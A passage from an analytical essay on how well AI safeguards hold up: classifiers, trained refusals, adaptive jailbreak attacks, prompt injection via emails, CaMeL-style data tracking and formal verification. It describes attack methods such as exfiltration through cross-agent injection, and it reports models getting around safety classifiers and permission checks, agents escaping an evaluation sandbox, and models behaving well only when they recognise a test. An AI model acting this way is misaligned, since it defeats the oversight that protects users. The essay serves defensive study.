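- it leaves safe prompts unchanged
- every prompt has a score below τ after rewriting.

A gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one must cross the border between them. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, so it also leaves the prompt at the border unchanged. That prompt scores exactly τ, so it fails the requirement that a safe prompt score below τ.

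A version of the theorem covers wrappers that rewrite prompts at random. Let g(x) be the average score of the rewrites of prompt x. If g is continuous and equals f for all safe prompts, then some prompt on the border has an average score of τ after rewriting. Suppose τ is 0.5 and half of the rewrites of this prompt score 0.3. The other half must then average 0.7, which is unsafe. If the scores of a border prompt's rewrites vary, some must therefore be above τ, and an attacker can resubmit the prompt until the wrapper produces one of them.

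How much this matters depends on the assumption that g is continuous. Bhatt and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover a random defence whose probability of rejecting a prompt can jump. Text also changes in whole characters, so no gradual path connects one prompt to another unless the analysis supplies one. Bhatt and colleagues also give a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't need continuity, but it shows only that a wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone and makes all the others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Any filter that replaces every dangerous request with the same harmless text does this, and nobody would regard it as a fault.

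SmoothLLM falls outside the theorem too, since it garbles harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Trained refusals, output filters and human review also fall outside it. In the theorem, the failure also occurs at the border, where behaviour is only just unacceptable. If developers set τ low enough, a prompt on the border produces at worst an awkward answer. Showing that a region stays clearly unsafe requires the further condition that the score rises steeply enough beyond the border.

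Their own experiment shows how much the theorem depends on its assumption of continuity. They scored GPT-3.5 on a grid of prompts that varied in how indirect the request was and how much authority the user claimed, and 66 of the 82 squares were unsafe. They then simulated wrappers that replace an unsafe prompt with a safer one nearby. These wrappers are discontinuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A wrapper that could move a prompt by one square left 55 squares unsafe, and one that could move it by eight squares left none.

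A bounds check is also discontinuous, since it accepts index 3 of a four-item array and rejects index 4. A filter that blocked prompts with a probability rising smoothly from 0 to 1 would let some of them through half the time, and an attacker would resubmit those. A sharp cut-off avoids this, but someone still has to decide where it goes. Comparing two numbers is enough for an array, but for a request to a language model, developers usually have to train another model to decide, and that model also makes mistakes.

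## AI safeguards that have error rates but no secret randomness

Companies that sell access to language models already use trained models as safeguards. They train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests. They add classifiers, which are separate models that check what a user sends or what the language model writes and can block it. They also run monitors, which search conversations or an AI agent's actions for signs of misuse, often afterwards. Unlike ASLR, none of these safeguards depends on a randomly chosen secret. Each is a statistical safeguard because it has an error rate that its developers measured on a sample of inputs.

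Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, gives figures for trained refusals without the classifiers. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and graded the responses strictly. Through the API, 94.67% of the responses were harmless, and this rose to 99.53% with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its claude.ai app. On 112 malicious tasks that involved operating a computer, the model refused 85.71% of the time. These rates describe fixed lists of requests, and someone who keeps rewording a refused request may succeed much more often.

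### The comparison with ASLR

| | ASLR | Classifier or trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a secret? | yes, the random addresses | no random secret, though the model's weights may be confidential |
| Does each copy get a new one? | yes, at each program start or boot | no, all copies are identical |
| Can anyone calculate the chance of failure? | yes, for blind guesses | no, only measure it on a sample |
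| Does one success carry over to other copies? | usually not | usually yes |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A company can keep them secret, but they don't provide the kind of protection that a random memory address does. They are the same on every server until the company retrains the model, and an attacker doesn't need to read them, because the attacker can submit inputs and learn from each response how the safeguard handles that input.

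A classifier's measured failure rate, unlike the chance of guessing a random address, depends on who wrote the test requests.

The most damaging difference from ASLR is that an attack that works on one AI system can be reused against others. Under ASLR, an attacker who has found libc on one server normally has to find it again on the next. Anthropic's example is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and if the attack works, it can compromise every agent that summarises the email. Attacks can also carry over between models. Anthropic tested its recent models with browser attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and some still succeeded when the extra safeguards were off.

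### Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the classifiers that Anthropic uses against requests for help with weapons. Developers describe what the classifiers should block and allow in a "constitution", then use language models to generate training examples from it. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

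The successors need far less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges each answer together with the question. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to the language model's internal activity, screens all traffic with almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions by paying people to attack them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, where "useful" meant scoring at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer.

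| System | Relative cost | Real queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| The same in two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

There was a large, clear fall in compute overhead. The refusal rate fell less than a comparison of the headline figures would suggest, from 0.073% of queries in the previous generation to 0.05%. The previous generation's headline figure of 0.38% is a share of conversations, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05%.

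The gain in robustness is uncertain because the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Results also depend on who attacks the system. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak (an attack that worked on all eight questions) for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

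A successful attack may not give the attacker the model's full abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise the conversation. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. This loss of accuracy benefits defenders, and an attack's success rate doesn't measure it. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

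Anthropic now depends heavily on such classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its two strongest public models share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The extra protection can inconvenience honest users. When Fable launched, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The system passes flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic blocks some harmless or low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable than for earlier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology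 safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 announced a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

A stricter classifier stops more attackers, but it also stops more of the biologists and security engineers whose requests resemble the attackers' requests. ASLR doesn't have this trade-off. Each additional bit of entropy halves an attacker's chance of guessing an address, and the program still accepts every legitimate request.

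One outside company also spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for known software flaws, and did not get one from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that the model had done only what its policy allows in all 11, but in four cases the testers got an exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing steps. A classifier can therefore apply its policy without error and still contribute to harm, much as a program with no memory errors can still let unauthorised users log in.

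### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 12 published defences for language models by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. According to Nasr and colleagues, most of the original papers gave attack success rates close to zero, but those papers had used fixed lists of old attacks or standard automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attackers who studied each defence and adjusted every attempt based on earlier ones. These attackers defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

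Two of the defences were extra instructions reminding the model of its real task. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, two automated methods succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

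Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. They also attacked the defences one at a time. Their results therefore don't show that an attacker could beat a commercial service that combines several safeguards and watches for abuse. The results still show that a low error rate on known attacks is almost no evidence of how a defence will perform against new ones. There is better evidence for Anthropic's classifiers, because people spent over 1,700 hours trying to beat the final version.

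Fable 5.1's error rate depends heavily on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan tested it against a fixed collection of prompt injections, and 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which was trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and a newer version trained for longer succeeded in 56.87%. Anthropic considers the newer test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, since a real attacker wouldn't normally know the target so well or get 200 attempts per scenario. That is reasonable, but the model was the same in both tests, so the increase from 9.26% to 56.87% came entirely from a better attacker.

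### Why one trial per prompt is not enough

Language models choose each word partly at random. Developers set a "temperature" that controls how much the choice varies, and at any setting well above zero the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. This randomness is not a defence, because the attacker can ask again, as with the Nag Factor, and may get a different answer.

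Many tests send each prompt once and report the share that succeed, which can hide large differences in risk. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 1% of prompts in such a test. In the first, every prompt has a 1% chance of working each time it is sent. In the second, one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do. If an attacker sends each prompt 100 times, 63% of prompts will succeed at least once against the first model, but only 1% will against the second.

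Published results for repeated attempts fall between these extremes. The table compares them with the results expected if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for an agent without extra safeguards that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
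|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.99% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Repetition raises the risk a great deal in every row, but by less than the formula for independent attempts predicts, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. After 100 attempts, most of the easy targets have been breached, and almost every attack on the rest fails. For Opus 4.5, using the formula would overestimate the risk, while reporting only the 4.7% would greatly underestimate it.

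The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Attacks on the computer-using agent succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with its extra safeguards on.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that single trials err in the opposite direction and exaggerate how well attacks work. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and its verdict can also vary at random. If seven answers out of ten are clearly harmful and three are borderline, the measured success rate can be anything from 70% to 100%, depending on how the judge classifies the borderline ones. When Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rates didn't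 fall at all when the judge's temperature was zero, so the judge's randomness had caused the whole drop. Some of these tests used only ten prompts, so the figures are rough.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different sources of chance. If the model's answers vary, an attacker can benefit by asking again, so testers should count a prompt as successful if any attempt succeeds. If only the judge's verdicts vary, asking again does no extra harm but can produce false successes. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful would report at least one success in 63% of sets of 100 harmless answers. Testers therefore need many attempts per prompt and a reliable check on each apparent success, which Nasr and colleagues did by hand.

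### Layers that fail together

Developers usually respond to imperfect safeguards by combining several. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, only 0.01% of attacks get past both when the failures are independent, but 1% still do when both miss the same attacks.

Let p be the share that each safeguard misses and c the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share that both miss is

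p² + c × p × (1 − p)

With p = 1%, even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit.

| Correlation between failures | Both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | – |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 51 times as many |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times as many |

DieHard's replicas fail independently because each gets its own random layout. Two classifiers trained on similar examples have no such source of independence. Anthropic describes two layers in its coding agent, one that inspects incoming material and one that checks outgoing actions, and writes that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". Having to defeat both doesn't make their failures statistically independent, because instructions that look ordinary might get past both for the same reason.

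Cunningham and colleagues measured shared errors between safeguards on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Claude. Two of the classifiers were language models of different sizes, trained on the same kind of data. Their scores were more closely correlated than those of the larger classifier and the probe. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The probe reads the protected model's internal activity instead of its text, which may be why it makes different mistakes.

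This is good evidence that adding a different method helps more than adding a second model of the same type, but it doesn't establish how often both layers would miss a new attack. Cunningham and colleagues measured correlation over old attacks, and they chose each classifier's weight using the same data they used to compare the classifiers. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for inputs that both miss, and those may be rare in any sample of past attempts.

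Failures shared between whole models matter too, for instance when a developer uses one language model to check another. Gray Swan built its fixed collection of prompt injections from 1,804 attacks that worked on several different models. The collection shows that attackers can find many shared weaknesses, but it can't show how common these weaknesses are, because Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several models.

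The benefit of a second layer also depends on how the layers are connected. In the arrangement above, a harmful request has to pass both. In a *cascade*, the second classifier examines only what the first has flagged, so a harmful request gets through if either one misses it. If each stage misses 1% of harmful requests, the cascade misses 1.99% when the failures are independent but only 1% when both stages fail on the same requests, so correlation helps here. Cascades save computation and avoid false refusals, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures show, but they can't block anything the first stage doesn't flag. Developers therefore set the first stage to flag far more than they expect to block.

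Layers can also interfere with each other. When Fable's cybersecurity classifier flags a request as possible misuse, it passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with Gray Swan's newer attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful prompt injection came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against cyber misuse seems to have increased the risk of prompt injection, although the requests that triggered it may also have contained the stronger attacks. In the test with the fixed collection, the older model was no easier to attack than Fable.

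Another layer in the same test, probes that look for prompt injections, did cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes would still be valuable against an attacker who gets only one or two attempts.

### Limiting the number of attempts

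Companies can limit attempts by detecting attackers, banning their accounts and retraining the classifiers. This helps for the same reason that crash monitoring helps under ASLR. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker is almost certain to succeed within 500 attempts but has only a 4.9% chance of succeeding within five.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can usually record attackers' practice attempts, which most software makers can't do. Someone who wants to attack a browser can install it at home and practise for months without anyone knowing, whereas someone attacking a closed AI model normally has to send each attempt to the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This allows the company to look for patterns across many requests that seem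 harmless individually.

Retraining can also be fast. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and a jailbreak technique soon prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models were available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic can protect every user of its service at once by installing a new classifier, whereas a software patch protects only those who install it. However, the 99% figure measures only how well Anthropic repaired one known weakness, and the next attacker will probably use a different one.

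Strict limits are harder to apply to an AI service than to a server that crashes. A healthy server rarely crashes, so five crashes are strong evidence of a fault or an attack, but honest users trigger classifiers regularly. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of queries, someone who sends 10,000 a month will get five flags on average, and a rule that bans people after five will probably ban them in the first month. The rule would be even worse for biologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. Companies can reduce the problem by having people or stronger models review flagged accounts, but attackers can make more attempts during the review.

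An attacker can also open new accounts. Five attempts on each of 100 accounts bring the total back to 500, unless the company checks identities or recognises that the accounts belong to the same attacker. Restricting the most capable version to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, makes new accounts much harder to get.

Bans don't work well against prompt injection, because the attacker need not have an account. The person whose agent reads the hostile email is the victim, so banning them would protect nobody. Each recipient also gives the attacker another attempt. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, an email sent to 1,000 agents would succeed about once on average. The company can still search its records for text that appears in many conversations and block it, if it notices in time.

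Limits come too late if an attacker needs only one success. A ban stops someone who needs the model's help every day for a month, but it doesn't remove instructions that the person has already copied.

These limits mostly disappear with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Attackers can run such a model on their own computers, try as often as they like and leave no record with the developer. They can also omit any separate classifier and train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot replace the copies people already have. A hosting company can still monitor customers who use an open model on its servers, but attackers can avoid that company.

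Open models may also weaken the limits on closed ones. In *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues assume that an attacker may practise on a substitute model before attacking the real one. If attacks carry over to the real model, much of the trial and error happens where the company can't see it. The attacker might then need too few attempts on the closed service to attract attention.

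### Accidents, hostile users and the model itself

A measured error rate is most useful when nobody is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker would look for the tasks an AI agent handles worst. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 1 out of 10,000 ordinary tasks. If a company's customers give the agent a million similar tasks, the company can expect about 100 such mistakes, and a second check that catches half of them is worth having. The estimate can still be wrong if customers start giving the agent work that differs from what was tested, as CrowdStrike's untested rule did.

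A hostile user searches for inputs that the safeguard fails on, so its average error rate over ordinary tasks no longer applies. The defender needs to know how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker learns from each failure and how much harm one success can do. Tests with adaptive attackers are much better evidence of this protection than large samples of normal traffic.

The hardest case is a model that chooses when to misbehave. If it did so once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have only a 1% chance of including an instance. A larger test would help if the misbehaviour were random, but the model might behave well whenever it recognised a test and misbehave only when it expected to succeed. No number of tests it recognised would then reveal the problem. Identical copies might also all make the same choice on the same day, so running many of them would not average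 out the risk.

Nobody has shown that current models do this deliberately over long periods. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found that the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, though this figure includes only detected cases. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term deception. In separate tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the best of Anthropic's models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two related limits of its assessment. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may have harmful behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances and are harder to find than expected.

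Secret randomness could help with this case. If a company chose 1% of a model's actions at random for careful review, and the model couldn't predict which, there would be a 63% chance of reviewing at least one harmful action from a model that misbehaved 100 times. Because that probability comes from the company's random draws, the model couldn't lower it by timing its misbehaviour carefully, but could by misbehaving less often. A single harmful action would escape review 99% of the time. Reviewers would also have to recognise the harmful actions they saw, and someone would have to measure their error rate.

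## Fixed limits and proofs for AI systems

Reviewing a random sample of a model's actions can miss a harmful one, but ordinary code around the model can block certain actions every time. This code is the closest thing AI systems have to a bounds check.

A language model can't send an e-mail or delete a file by itself. It writes a request for a conventional program to carry out, and that program can check the request first. If a company gives an agent a database account with permission to read but not to write, no prompt can make the agent delete a record through that account. A sandbox restricts the agent's whole environment in the same way, for example by running its code on a machine with no network connection. Permissions and sandboxes don't rely on recognising attacks, so an attacker can't get past them by rewording a prompt.

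The Economist suggested that AI engineers should copy Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust their iron and so built in plenty of redundancy. The software developer Simon Willison replied in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that this doesn't work for security, because an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that get through. An attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison recommends removing one of the three, but an assistant that answers e-mail needs them all.

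### An e-mail passes through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three and controls how data moves between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the e-mail, and writes a short program: fetch the last e-mail, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
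2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and tags the contents as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns an address. The address came from the e-mail, so it inherits the tag.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

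Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023. This split stops a hostile e-mail from adding steps to the program, but the e-mail can still supply a false address for Bob. CaMeL's tags and policies deal with that attack.

| What the attacker writes in the e-mail | Result |
|---|---|
| an order to forward the whole inbox | nothing, because the program has no forwarding step |
| the attacker's address, given as Bob's | the interpreter refuses or asks the user |
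| the address of another trusted contact, given as Bob's | the reminder goes to the wrong person |
| a false claim, when the user has asked for a summary | the claim can appear in the summary |

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before it sees any of the data, and this alone makes some tasks fail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. Using CaMeL on each agent, with no security policies, lowered the average completion rate by 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

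CaMeL's policies reduce the number of ordinary tasks it completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with the policies off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a similar trade-off on a wider set of tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, the best result in the comparison, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

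Some tasks fail because untrusted data has to determine something important. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants the recipient and amount to come from that file. A policy that prevents untrusted data from determining the recipient also blocks this payment. The interpreter can ask the user to approve the payment, but Willison worries that people who see many such requests will start to approve everything. User approval would then have an error rate, as a classifier does, because some harmful actions would be approved.

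CaMeL is also harder to apply to agents that must react to what they see, such as those that operate a computer through the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents and reports that larger models kept up to 57% of their performance. It also describes branch steering, an attack in which whoever controls a page chooses which of the program's existing steps runs, for example by showing a warning instead of a price.

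According to Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and think this loss is often worth accepting.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's guarantee holds only as far as its interpreter tracks the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when one agent calls another, even when every agent runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model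 read the hidden instruction and added a step that e-mailed the data out.

The fix is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and have the interpreter enforce the separation. In tests with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. The extra restriction lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't measure how much protection the design adds for that model. Any benefit would be against attacks outside the test, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model.

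Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's protection within a single agent. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track data. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, such as whether an account holds more than $5,000, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find a balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar. An outside attacker can't normally write the program needed for this, so it matters mainly if the planning model is compromised.

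To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean that changing only the untrusted inputs doesn't change the probabilities of the trusted results, leaving aside runs that never finish. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the language model, so it applies to every agent written in LLMbda. A program can override a label only with an explicit "endorse" step, which reviewers can look for.

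Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. About two-thirds of the attacks were easy to resist, because they needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents with instructions for a different payment. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats they meant to stop.

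Garby and colleagues found a failure in CaMeL when they ran it without policies. When the planning model was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, it wrote a loop with a branch for each tool. The program still determined every possible action, as the design requires, but it allowed all of them, so whoever wrote the file could choose which ones to run.

### What a limit on actions guarantees

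Let u be the user's request and x the untrusted data. A system like CaMeL aims to guarantee that

for every x: actions(u, x) ⊆ A(u)

where A(u) is the set of actions that the program written for u contains and the policies allow. No failure probability appears in this statement, and it holds whatever the attacker writes. But x can still influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes, and the statement doesn't cover whether an action is wise or an answer true.

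Bounds checks have the same limitation, since they don't stop logic errors. Programmers can accept this because preventing memory errors, which may let an attacker take over the whole program, removes a great deal of danger. With an AI agent, much more of the danger comes from actions it is allowed to take. An agent allowed to edit code can add a flaw to it, and one allowed to answer patients can give them bad advice.

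A limit can still cap some kinds of damage. If an agent can spend no more than $1,000 a day, it can waste at most $30,000 in a 30-day month, even if its judgement is poor or someone deceives it. The harm from a false answer can't be capped this way, because it depends on what the reader does with the answer.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the rules from single actions to whole plans. Before the agent uses any tool, a model checker (a program that explores every path through a plan) tests the plan against rules such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must eventually resolve or escalate it". CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for a computer-security team's agent. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, which the researchers expected because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. In a separate test on 97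 ordinary tasks, both systems permitted 22 plans that did not do what the user wanted.

Even a rule that the checker enforces perfectly can fail to achieve its purpose. One of CaMeLoT's rules is meant to make the agent get a person's approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but the formula requires only that the plan call the approval-request tool first. In the researchers' example of a safe plan, the next step disconnects the computer without checking the answer. Unless the tool itself stops the plan until somebody agrees, the computer would be disconnected even if the person refused.

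A fixed limit also depends on the surrounding code implementing it correctly. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke out of an evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August.

### Proofs about what an AI system will do

Some researchers want guarantees about the consequences of an AI system's actions as well as the actions themselves. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should run only as *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run nothing else. AI could write the code and the proof, but people would keep control of the specification and would not let AI write the program that checks proofs. Nobody would then have to trust the AI, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. One existing checker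 for mathematical proofs has 300 lines of Python.

They consider neural networks too messy to verify easily, so they would use AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* described a toy example in which an automated tool turned a network that had learned to add numbers into Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. But most tasks that people give language models lack the exact definition that addition has.

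Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can make powerful AI safe. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful adversary may find it. This is correct for a precisely described computer. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

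*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, each with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The paper's examples range from software to household robots.

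| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| translate a program from C to Rust | the same behaviour, without certain classes of security flaw | the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| drive a car | ranked rules, with a smaller core set for unfamiliar situations | the car, the road, the weather and other people's behaviour |
| help at home | do the chores and harm nobody | the layout of homes and the robot's constraints |

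The C-to-Rust task is close to existing work on verified software. The others are harder because the model has to include people.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees begin at level 8. Level 9 is a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit can be above zero, so a strong guarantee doesn't require certainty.

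They also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Over 1,000 steps, this guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe if ε is one in a thousand, but a 99.9% chance if ε is one in a million. But ε is only an estimate of how well people understand the world, and an attacker can raise it by finding situations that the model describes wrongly.

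### Can anyone specify harm?

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

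Harm to people is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body, and mapping just one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* said such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

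One commenter called Dickson's argument a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and such a machine could check each order against a list without simulating a human body. This is a good defence of that example, but Dickson attacks a stronger claim, since Tegmark and Omohundro did ask for biochemical designs to be "provably safe for humans". A list is as exact as a bounds check, but it gives no protection against a new pathogen that isn't on it.

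In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. His main aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, for example by proving that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys.

Another commenter agreed that a proof can cover a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. But the program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule that out, a proof would need a model of every system the program can reach. Omohundro's approach would partly solve this by verifying the database server too. That could work for servers, but nobody can redesign human bodies or societies to make them easy to verify.

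Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Another is that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because such an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might follow.

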